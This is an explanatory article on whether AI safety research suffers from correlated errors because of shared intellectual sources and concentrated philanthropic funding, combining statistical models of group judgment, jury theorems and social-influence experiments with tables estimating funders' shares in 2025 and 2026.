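# Correlated errors in AI safety: shared intellectual sources and concentrated funding

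## What is the worry about shared sources and few funders?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm through misuse or loss of human control. A few philanthropic funders pay for much of this work, and many of the people who do it belong to one intellectual community, with the same reading, courses and advisers. Some people inside and outside the field worry that this leads to correlated errors, which are mistakes that people tend to make together because they share evidence, assumptions, incentives or advisers. If so, adding more people or projects protects the field from mistakes less than it would if their errors were independent.

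Suppose ten organisations run different projects, with different staff, boards and methods. One writes tests that show whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon. Another designs ways to supervise a model that may be working against its operators. Others train young researchers, collect data on AI progress, or try to place outside inspectors inside AI companies. All ten organisations assume that very capable AI will arrive within a few years and that the companies building it will cooperate with safety researchers. If the companies stop cooperating, the inspectors lose their access, nobody adopts the supervision methods, and the trained researchers have no models to work on. If very capable AI is thirty years away, the tests and methods fit systems that nobody will be using by then. In either case the ten projects fail together, as would any other project based on the same assumptions.

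### AI safety work and the questions it depends on

*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), an appeal by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, divides AI safety work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means knowing what AI systems can do. Evaluators use the Cybench tasks, for example, to test a model's hacking ability before release. Safeguards are technical or legal protections, such as the nonprofit Redwood Research's work on safety protocols that still work when a model tries to subvert them. Capacity means people and institutions, supported through scholarships, training programmes and introductory courses.

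How much any of this is worth depends on unsettled questions, which people in the field call cruxes. *Crux*, an entry by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines the word in terms of one person's beliefs. A belief C is a crux for a belief B if changing your mind about C would also change your mind a lot about B. In arguments about strategy, people use the word a little more loosely to mean a disputed question whose answer would change what someone thinks people should do.

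The most familiar crux is timelines, meaning how soon very capable AI will arrive. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, the safety researcher Shlegeris (2020) listed the beliefs without which Shlegeris would have worked on something else. One was that an AI able to do every kind of intellectual work humans do might be less than fifty years off, and might come before any other change on that scale. If AI were 500 years away and nanotechnology only twenty, Shlegeris argued, working on AI safety now would make no sense. By 2025 the discussion had moved to shorter timelines, and Coefficient Giving pointed to many experts who expected smarter-than-human systems within a decade. Timelines affect budgets because some grants take years to produce results. A doctoral scholarship, for example, looks much worse to someone who expects such systems in three years than to someone who expects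 them in twenty.

People also disagree about how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI system pursue the aims its designers intend. *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the pessimistic end of the debate, says present techniques are not on course to meet even a standard its author considers very low, which is an AI that completes one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. A reader who agrees will see little point in refining those techniques and may prefer to stop development. That raises the question, included in *List your AI x-risk cruxes*, of whether the world could agree on a pause if there were a clear enough signal.

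Cooperation with AI companies is a crux because so much safety work depends on them to put it into practice. A supervision protocol, for example, protects nobody until a company runs it. Someone who expects the companies to shut researchers out, or to listen and change nothing, has reason to fund legislation and public pressure instead.

But people disagree about the value of public advocacy. Some funders and organisations fear that partisan campaigning will turn the other party against AI safety. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) thinks the effect runs the other way, at least once an issue has become prominent and popular, because a politician who takes it up then gains from it and does it no harm. A funder who accepts this will support groups that a more cautious funder would avoid.

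### Donors, funds and grantmakers

The word "funder" covers three roles: the donor owns the money, the fund distributes it, and the grantmaker decides who receives it. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, the technology investor Jaan Tallinn supplies most of the money, the fund organises the process, and part-time evaluators assess the applications, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Each party's influence varies. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, gives donors full control of their giving but makes it easy to defer to its evaluators. The evaluators are in effect the grantmakers if a donor always takes their advice, but a donor who often overrules them is the grantmaker.

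Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with the resources they have. Its members compare causes before committing money or a career to one, and many concluded early on that risks from AI deserved far more attention than they were getting. The movement became an early and major source of money and people for AI safety. Shlegeris gave the 2020 talk on cruxes to Stanford's student EA club.

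Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, grew out of the same concern with giving effectively. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017. Since 2015 it has worked on AI safety, now one of about a dozen causes it funds (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Tuna and Moskovitz remain its main donors, and they have also supported the effective altruism community, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. Coefficient Giving sometimes finds an opportunity that Good Ventures prefers not to fund, and names some conservative groups working on AI policy as a possible example.

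The number of funds is therefore a poor guide to how many people's money or judgment is involved. Manifund lists Moskovitz as a donor to three funds with different evaluators: Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, and the first round of Lightcone Commons.

### The claim, link by link

Coefficient Giving has raised this worry about itself. It describes its and Good Ventures' combined share of AI safety philanthropy as "concentrated", and says that other donors can correct its blind spots. A critic who thinks much less of the field makes a related complaint. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) dismisses predictions that AI is about to destroy humanity as crank claims, and asks who pays the organisations that present themselves as independent evaluators of AI.

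The worry consists of three claims. First, the people who judge the central questions of AI safety share sources, so their errors are correlated. Second, a dominant funder strengthens the shared error and makes it harder to correct. Third, having many projects therefore does not average out the risk as the "many separate gambles" argument assumes. A person can accept one claim and reject another, and different evidence bears on each.

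Suppose ten researchers estimate when very capable AI will arrive, and all of them rely on the same forecast. If the forecast is off by ten years, their estimates will be too, and the ten estimates together provide only as much evidence as one. Deference has a similar effect. It means adopting or moving toward another person's view because of who holds it, without assessing the argument oneself. Shlegeris described doing this knowingly, and said it was useful to learn what Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, believed, even without knowing why. Deferring in this way isn't foolish, and a shared source may well be right. Biologists learn from much the same textbooks, and that isn't a reason to think biology is wrong. Shared sources don't lead to shared errors if people who have read the same things still disagree about the cruxes, or if they agree because each has checked the matter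 separately.

A dominant funder can lead researchers to share its errors without pressuring anyone. If it is mistaken about a crux, it will support projects that make sense on its mistaken view. The people who run those projects gain salaries, publications and students, and some of them later advise the funder. People who disagree with the view find it harder to stay in the field long enough to show why it is wrong. When there are several donors of similar size, a critic turned down by one can apply to another. This part of the claim fails if the dominant funder readily funds people who think it is wrong, or if those people can easily find money elsewhere.

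The last step in the argument responds to a common reassurance that any one project may fail, but a field that takes many good gambles will come out ahead. The philosopher Michael Zhao sets out the reasoning behind this reassurance in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. He imagines a disease that has infected 1,000 people in a city. One response has a 50% chance of saving all of them and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The other saves 400 for certain, and many people would choose it. If a hundred cities face the same choice with independent results and all of them gamble, they can expect to save 50,000 people instead of 40,000, and the chance that gambling does no better than the safe policy is about 2.8%. Good luck in some cities tends to offset bad luck in others, so the spread of the total grows only with the square root of the number of gambles, while the expected total grows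 in proportion to that number.

All of this depends on the results being independent. Zhao gives the example of a bet that wins $200 or loses $100 on a coin toss. A hundred of these bets are attractive together if each has its own toss. If a single toss settles all hundred, the only possible results are a gain of $20,000 and a loss of $10,000, and nobody who refused one bet would accept the hundred. Zhao adds that uncertainty about morality is like the single toss, because the same moral theory is true on every occasion. The arrival date of very capable AI looks similar, because it is a single fact on which all ten organisations have bet.

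If each of the ten projects has an even chance of success and they are independent, all ten fail about once in a thousand times. If their success instead depends entirely on one shared assumption, which has an even chance of being true, all ten fail half the time. The expected number of successes is five in both cases, so a funder who cared only about that number could ignore the correlation. The correlation matters when one success can substitute for another. If any one of ten safeguards would be enough to prevent a disaster, relying on the same assumption lowers the chance of preventing it from near certainty to a half.

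Even when gambles are independent, a risk-averse donor may need to face a great many of them before it makes sense to favor long shots. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson compares a gift that cures one person of blindness with a gift that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of curing 101. He calculates in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* that a donor for whom four times as many cures count only twice as much would have to face this choice more than 2,500 times before the long shots became the better policy. A decision with high enough stakes can also outweigh any fixed number of smaller ones. We can therefore conclude little from the number of projects alone. It also matters how many of them would still be useful if their common assumptions turned out false.

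### Judgments, outcomes and income

People arguing about concentration often conflate correlated judgments, correlated project outcomes, and dependence on the same source of income, but each can occur without the others.

Judgments correlate when people hold the same mistaken belief for the same reason, but the outcomes of their projects need not be correlated. For example, every grantmaker might overrate doctoral scholarships because they all relied on one optimistic survey. Some students would still do well and others would not, depending on their ability, supervisor and topic. But the grantmakers would have misjudged the average and spent money that would have done more elsewhere. A colleague who had never seen the survey might have caught the mistake.

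Outcomes can correlate even when nobody has made a mistake. Ten directors might each estimate the chance of company cooperation as well as the evidence allows, decide the odds are good enough, and go ahead. If the companies then withdraw, all ten projects fail. A few projects designed to work without the companies would have helped, but more independent judgment would not have, because the directors' judgments were already sound.

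Dependence on the same income is a separate risk. A project based on true assumptions can still close because its donor runs out of money or loses interest. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022 is the field's best-known example. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. That would protect them against losing a donor, but not against a mistaken belief that all their donors share.

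Separate donors may also depend on the same thing, the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, ties the next wave of funding to the stock-market listings of two AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, written partly before Anthropic's listing, asks what a crash in the value of AI companies would do to the field, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have large financial stakes in AI. One commenter whom Chen quotes thinks this may be fine, because safety money would be worth much less if AI stalled. That may be right about the money, but slower progress in AI could undermine the assumption behind the ten organisations' plans and cut off their income at the same time.

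## Why do shared errors survive when many judgments are combined?

If one forecaster guesses too high and another too low, the average of their guesses will be closer to the truth than a typical guess. If both guess too high, averaging helps much less, even with a third person who also guesses too high. Most groups fall between these cases. People who have read the same reports seldom make exactly the same mistake, but part of each person's error comes from the shared reading, and averaging removes only the part that is that person's own.

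### Averaging judgments whose errors correlate

Suppose n people estimate how many years AI will take to reach some milestone. Each person's error is their estimate minus the true answer. Each error has variance s², which is the average squared error if nobody's estimates are too high or too low on average. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if one person's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if everyone always makes the same error.

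The error of the group's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. To get its variance, square that sum, take the average value, and divide by n². Multiplying out the square gives n squared errors, each worth s² on average, and n(n − 1) products of two different people's errors, each worth rs² on average. The variance of the group's average is therefore

(ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

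As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. Suppose one person typically misses by ten years, measured as the square root of the variance. The average of a hundred people's estimates would typically miss by about one year if their errors were independent, but by about five and a half years if their errors correlated at 0.3. With that correlation, averaging a million estimates would do hardly any better.

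We can also ask how many fully independent people would do as well as the correlated group. The average of m independent judgments has variance s²/m. Setting this equal to the formula above gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging n equally accurate judgments whose errors correlate at r is only as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, ten people count as 2.7 independent judges and a hundred count as about 3.3. Adding more people would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, established the general result that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low". Lowering the correlation raises the limit. Ten people whose errors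 correlate at 0.1 count as 5.3 independent judges, more than any number of people whose errors correlate at 0.3.

The group may not notice the problem, because a shared error doesn't show up as disagreement. In the example with a hundred people, an observer who wrongly assumed the estimates were independent would conclude from their spread that the average was probably within about 0.8 years of the truth, when its typical error is more than six times that.

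### Why experts agree

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) collects measurements of how closely experts' forecasts agree. In one study, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* used the same five pieces of information to estimate how many pages of advertising the magazine sold in each year from 1965 to 1978. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

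These figures measure agreement between forecasts, not between errors, so they aren't values of r. Two perfect forecasters would agree completely without making any errors. But high agreement still limits what extra experts can add. In a formula Robin Hogarth published in 1978, the correlation between a group's average forecast and the truth equals the typical member's correlation with the truth multiplied by the square root of n/(1 + (n − 1)c), where n is the number of members and c is the correlation between their forecasts. The multiplier is 1.26 for the thirteen people at *Time* and would be 1.29 with an unlimited number of similar colleagues.

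Broomell and Budescu explain agreement among experts by treating each expert's opinion as a weighted average of the available clues plus random noise. Experts agree more if they weight the clues similarly, but the correlation among the clues matters most. If two noise-free experts each rely on one clue, and the clues are different, their opinions will correlate exactly as strongly as the two clues do. Similarly, two researchers who have read different papers can share an error if both papers used the same dataset.

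Noise lowers the correlation between experts, so careless judges look more independent than careful ones. Lower correlation is therefore not always worth a loss of accuracy. Hogarth's formula puts accuracy and correlation on the same scale, and implies that a group can sometimes gain more by adding a person who thinks differently than by adding a more accurate person who thinks like everyone else.

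### Juries that share their evidence

Many cruxes are yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI companies will keep cooperating with safety researchers. The classic result about how groups answer such questions is Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Suppose each juror has the same chance of voting correctly, this chance is above one half, and, once the correct answer is known, one juror's vote doesn't help predict another's. Then the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows, even if each juror is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

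Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that real juries and many expert panels violate Condorcet's independence assumption. In a real courtroom, if you knew that a defendant was guilty and learned that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would give you no reason to change your prediction about the eleventh.

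In their model, the truth affects the evidence and the evidence affects the votes. Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors interpret it independently, and each is more likely than not to reach the conclusion that an ideal observer would draw. But that conclusion can be false if, for example, the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to interpret the evidence as the ideal observer would. The chance that the verdict is true therefore approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading, and can't go higher.

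Suppose the evidence points the right way with probability 0.8, and each juror reads it correctly with probability 0.9. A single juror can be right by reading good evidence correctly or by misreading misleading evidence, which gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A huge jury is right 80% of the time. Jurors who were just as accurate individually, but had separate and independent evidence, would do far better:

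| Number of jurors | Majority right, separate evidence | Majority right, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 3 | 83% | 78% |
| 11 | 96% | 80% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 80% |

Three jurors with separate evidence are more accurate than a jury of any size whose members share the same evidence. The difference also affects how much an outsider should trust a consensus. If guilt and innocence seemed equally likely before the trial, a unanimous guilty vote by eleven jurors with separate evidence would make the odds of guilt roughly 100,000 to 1. With shared evidence, the odds would be only 4 to 1, even if ten million jurors voted unanimously. Near-unanimous agreement among AI safety researchers on a central disputed question is similarly weak evidence if they formed their views from the same few arguments.

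Earlier theorists had already studied jurors who follow an opinion leader or belong to a dominant school of thought. Dietrich and List point out that a large enough jury in those models still becomes almost certain to be right if the votes aren't too highly correlated, though it takes more jurors. Shared evidence is worse because it limits accuracy no matter how many jurors are added. New evidence can raise that limit. Suppose three large juries each examine their own body of evidence, and each body has an independent 80% chance of pointing the right way. The majority of the three verdicts will be right about 90% of the time.

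Considering only cases with the same evidence makes the votes independent, but it does not rescue Condorcet's theorem. When that evidence is misleading, each juror in the example is right only 10% of the time, so adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be wrong. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) see a fundamental tension of this kind between the theorem's two assumptions, that jurors are independent and that they are competent.

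### Ten projects that depend on one crux

The same reasoning applies to projects. Suppose ten projects will be useful only if AI companies cooperate with safety researchers, and there is a 60% chance that they will. If the companies cooperate, each project has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others. If they don't, all ten fail. Each project therefore has an overall chance of 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. Ten other projects could each have the same 18% chance of success but share no assumptions.

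Suppose a funder can back ten unrelated projects, each with an 18% chance of success, or ten projects that all need the same companies to cooperate. There is a 60% chance that the companies cooperate, and each project then has an independent 30% chance of success. The funder can expect 1.8 successes from either set. However, the chance that every project fails is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%, for the unrelated projects and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 42%, for the projects that need cooperation. Funding more projects that need cooperation barely reduces the chance of total failure, which can't fall below the 40% chance that the companies refuse. The chance that a hundred unrelated projects would all fail is about one in 400 million.

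A shared mistake in judgment, unlike correlated outcomes, also lowers the expected number of successes, because it sends money to the wrong projects.

A funder who wants to avoid total failure could replace five of the ten projects with ones designed for the case where the companies refuse to cooperate. Suppose each replacement has a 30% chance of success in that case and none otherwise. Five projects then have a chance whether or not the companies cooperate, and the probability that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The expected number of successes falls from 1.8 to 1.5, because the replacements can succeed only in the less likely case. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to have no successes than to have one.

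Correlation can even be an advantage when several projects must succeed. If preventing a disaster took at least three successes, the projects that share the crux would prevent it 37% of the time, and the unrelated projects 26% of the time, because shared assumptions make successes more likely to occur together.

### How worse forecasters can do better together

The variance formula describes how groups do on average. There is also an identity that holds exactly for every group and every numerical question:

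squared error of the crowd = average squared individual error − diversity of predictions

The crowd's prediction is the plain average of its members' predictions, and diversity is the average squared difference between the members' predictions and that average. The crowd's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the diversity. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call this identity the diversity prediction theorem, a name they take from a 2007 book by Scott Page. It holds because each member's error is the difference between that member's prediction and the crowd's, plus the crowd's own error. When these errors are squared and averaged over the members, the cross terms vanish because the differences from an average add up to zero.

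Suppose 20 people will apply to a training programme. Two like-minded forecasters predict 24 and 26. Their squared errors of 16 and 36 average 26, and their diversity is 1, so their joint prediction of 25 has a squared error of 25. Two forecasters who think differently predict 12 and 30. Each of them is further from the truth than either of the like-minded forecasters, and their squared errors of 64 and 100 average 82. But their diversity is 81, so their joint prediction of 21 has a squared error of only 1.

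Adding people who disagree doesn't always improve a group's prediction. If two forecasters predict 30 and 38, they have a diversity of 16, far more than the like-minded pair, but their joint prediction of 34 is much worse because their errors are larger and on the same side of the truth. Variety helps when it brings in errors in the opposite direction, or when it doesn't reduce individual accuracy too much. Because diversity is never negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. The crowd may still do worse than its best member, as the like-minded pair did.

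### When it makes sense to defer

Deferring to someone reduces diversity, but it can reduce individual error by more. Suppose ten people have independent errors and each typically misses by ten years. Their average typically misses by 3.2 years. A specialist with better information typically misses by two. If all ten adopt the specialist's estimate, their effective number of independent judgments falls to one, but the group's typical error also falls, from 3.2 years to two.

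In general, a group does better to copy a specialist than to average its own views if the specialist's error variance is below s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. This condition is easier to meet when the members' errors are more correlated. If the ten people's errors correlate at 0.3, their average misses by 6.1 years, and a much less accurate specialist would be worth copying. So a group with shared errors has more reason than most to listen to a well-informed outsider, but it gains nothing by deferring to someone whose information is no better than its own average and comes from the same sources.

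Even when people are right to defer, it helps to record their independent impressions before they do, meaning what they would believe from their own assessment of the arguments. If the ten people's errors are independent of one another and of the specialist's error, the best weighted average of all eleven estimates misses by about 1.7 years, compared with two for the specialist alone. Once everyone has adopted the specialist's number, averaging their answers can't improve on it, and an outsider who asks around may count the specialist's opinion eleven times.

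### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Psychologists and network scientists have tested whether groups become less accurate when their members influence one another. Lorenz and colleagues divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve. Each student made five successive estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police had recorded in 2006. Between estimates, students saw no one else's answers on two of the questions, the group's average on two, and everyone's estimates on the other two. The researchers paid for accuracy, with the top rate for estimates within 10% of the truth, so nobody had a financial reason to conform.

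Seeing each other's answers made the students' estimates much less diverse but did not significantly reduce the group's error. It also made the students more confident. The researchers sorted each group's twelve estimates by size. When the students had seen each other's answers, the true answer lay about one place closer to one end of the list, so someone relying on the range of the group's opinions would have been more likely to miss the truth.

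This result is less bleak than it sounds, because the diversity identity implies that if diversity falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, notes that a reanalysis of the Zurich data found this pattern. The students learned from one another, but the groups' averages improved little or not at all.

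Becker also reports a larger experiment, published with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Participants gave one estimate alone and then revised it twice. In 13 decentralised networks of 40 people, everyone had the same number of connections and saw the average estimate of those connections. In 13 centralised networks of the same size, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. Eight control groups of 40 revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

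In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but the groups became more accurate. The error of the average estimate fell by 10%, the error of the median by 12% and the typical individual's error by 23%. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3% and the group estimates didn't improve significantly. Becker attributes the improvement to people who started closer to the truth, who changed their answers less, even after allowing for how far their answers were from their neighbours', and so pulled the others towards them. This depends on people having some sense of how reliable they are, which they may have when counting sweets, but it is much less clear that they have it when forecasting technology that doesn't exist yet.

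The centralised networks didn't reliably improve or get worse overall, because the result depended on the central person's first estimate. When that estimate pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the average fell by 43%. When it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. These effects partly offset each other across 13 networks. A research field with one dominant adviser or funder resembles a single network, with no others to offset its error.

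The two experiments conflict over whether the group itself can improve when everyone has an equal say. Becker thinks the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement, and supports this with simulations based on its data. The original results show some sign of one, since Lorenz and colleagues found a slight fall in the groups' error, mainly when students saw the average. An experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl, cited in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), had also found that people became more accurate after seeing statistics or arguments from others.

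The two experiments also asked different kinds of questions. Most of the Zurich students guessed too low and a few guessed wildly high. Their average first estimate for the number of murders was 838, when the true figure was 198. The researchers therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses and came to 174. But the students who saw a group average saw the arithmetic mean, which the huge guesses had inflated. In the larger experiment, about half of the questions asked for percentages, where guesses can't be that high.

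Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, think differences in how first estimates are distributed explain much of the disagreement about social influence. They reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When the first estimates were spread evenly around their centre, groups did better if members had equal influence. When a few estimates were extremely high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. A plain average gives every extreme guess its full weight, but a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one.

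This complicates the view in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) that centralisation is the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds. Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive are probably skewed, since nobody can answer less than zero years and some people answer in centuries, so equal influence may not be the best arrangement for that question. However, having a leader helps in this model because the leader is chosen at random, whereas a field's main funder gets its influence from its money.

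## How concentrated is AI safety funding?

Coefficient Giving gives more money to AI safety than all the other funds in the field combined. According to figures Manifund compiled up to 1 November 2026, it accounted for about 72% of the funds' giving in 2025. Its share will be about 54% in 2026 if every fund gives what Manifund expects.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Share of 2026 |
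|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker for Good Ventures and other donors | $409m | $1,000m | 54.0% |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m | 13.5% |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors, with some funds of its own | $60m | $200m | 10.8% |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30m | $100m | 5.4% |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors | not listed | $100m | 5.4% |
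| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Organiser of grant rounds, mainly for Jaan Tallinn | $35m | $64m | 3.5% |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform for several donors, opened in 2026 | $0 | $45m | 2.4% |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15m | $40m | 2.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m | 1.1% |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes small grants | $0 | $11m | 0.6% |
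| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | not listed | $10m | 0.5% |
| Manifund | Open platform for proposals and donations | $6m | $8m | 0.4% |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m | 0.2% |
| Total | | $566.2m | $1,852m | 100% |

Coefficient's giving more than doubles between 2025 and 2026, but the combined giving of the other funders grows more than fivefold, from $157m to $852m. Much of that growth comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62%.

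### The effective number of funders

The largest funder's share doesn't depend on whether the remaining money comes from one rival or a hundred. Economists who study concentration in markets therefore often use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares. For 2025 it is

0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002² ≈ 0.54

The index is the chance that two dollars picked at random came from the same fund. For 2026, the five largest of the thirteen funds contribute 0.540² + 0.135² + 0.108² + 0.054² + 0.054², and the other eight add only about 0.002, for a total of 0.33. If N funds all gave the same amount, the index would be 1/N, so its inverse can serve as an effective number of funders. The effective number is about 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026.

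The index can also be used in the earlier formula for averaging judgments. Suppose each fund's judgment affects the field in proportion to its money, and the funds' errors are independent and have the same variance, s². The variance of the field's combined judgment is then s² multiplied by the index. At the 2026 index of 0.33, the combined judgment would be about as accurate as the average of three independent judgments. If the funds' errors instead have a correlation of 0.3, the variance becomes s²(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.33), and the three effective funders are equivalent to only about 1.9 independent judgments.

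### How reliable the figures are

Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses, and its largest, for Coefficient, is open to dispute. The 2025 figure adds $324m from a fund for AI to $85m from a fund for global catastrophic risks, which also supports work on other dangers. If only the AI fund were counted, Coefficient's share in 2025 would be 67%. Manifund also describes the $1bn for 2026 as money for catastrophic risks. But Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its technical AI safety, security and field-building commitments alone on track to pass $1bn, up from $351m in 2025, and counts more than $150m of biosecurity grants separately.

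Published grants would give a much lower total. By October, Coefficient's database showed only $287m for 2026 across the two funds. It didn't include a $160m grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, although Coefficient had announced it in July. Other entries are less well documented. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI grants by 1 November. Its $250m is Manifund's estimate, based partly on the foundation's statement in June that it was finalising more than $130m. Longview's $200m comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. AISTOF publishes no annual totals.

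Funders can also commit money years before they pay it. Coefficient's recent grants include more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research and $68m over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a Coefficient gift of $22.7m in October 2026, which is almost exactly a third of $68m and so is probably the first year's payment. If Coefficient counted only the first year of these two grants, its 2026 total would be about $80m lower and its share would be 52%.

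Some money appears in the table twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6m in 2025, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. As it closed, the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2m into the first round of Lightcone Commons. This double counting has little effect on Coefficient's share, because the funds most obviously affected are small. Removing Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund would raise that share only from 54% to 56%.

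### Companies, governments and donated computing

AI companies also pay for safety research, but the table leaves out their spending. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture together spent about $32m a year, with a range of $19m to $54m. McAleese guessed the size of each safety team and multiplied it by about twice a typical salary. The estimate is old, and McAleese thought it was probably too low even then, because companies spend more on computing than nonprofits do. Adding $148m of company spending to the 2026 total would reduce Coefficient's share to half, and adding about $1.15bn would reduce it to a third.

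Governments are a smaller source so far. The UK AI Security Institute awarded more than £27m (about $35m at $1.30 to the pound) to over 60 research projects in the first round of its Alignment Project, though not all of it is government money. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI contributed £5.6m, and the other backers include Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. Part of the fund is therefore already counted in Manifund's table.

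In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation have set up a joint programme to make AI more reliable for national security. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes a forum of companies, universities and government bodies that will choose university projects on understanding, controlling and hardening AI systems. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities for their views. It gives no total budget, but Govly's *DARPA AI Forge Program* (2026), a procurement listing, puts projects at $750,000 to $3m each for up to a year. Manifund reports that awards in the second round are about $1.5m. Twenty awards of that size would total $30m, a little less than SFF gave in 2025.

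The chipmaker NVIDIA has promised British researchers computing power, which they can use to run experiments but not to pay salaries. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) values this at $50m a year for five years. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) adds that UK cloud companies will supply the computing and that no grant payments are involved.

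The next table shows how these choices change the result. The last row assumes, for illustration, that three AI companies each spend $200m a year on safety.

| What counts | Coefficient's share | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, as Manifund lists it | 72% | 1.8 |
| 2025, with only Coefficient's AI fund | 67% | 2.1 |
| 2026, as Manifund expects it | 54% | 3.0 |
| 2026, without the OpenAI Foundation | 62% | 2.4 |
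| 2026, with the Alignment Project and NVIDIA | 52% | 3.3 |
| 2026, with those and $600m of company spending | 39% | 5.1 |

The total should include company spending if we want to know how many institutions decide which safety research happens, since a company can fund a method that Coefficient dislikes. But an outside organisation that loses its grant can't apply for the money a company spends on its own staff. For researchers who want to work independently of the companies, the rows without company spending are the better guide.

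### Earlier years

AI safety was a tiny field until recently. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that the field spent about $9m in 2017. By McAleese's estimates, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) gave about $46m in 2023, roughly one and a half times as much as the second-largest funder, SFF, which gave about $30m. In 2025 Coefficient gave nearly seven times as much as Longview, by then the second largest.

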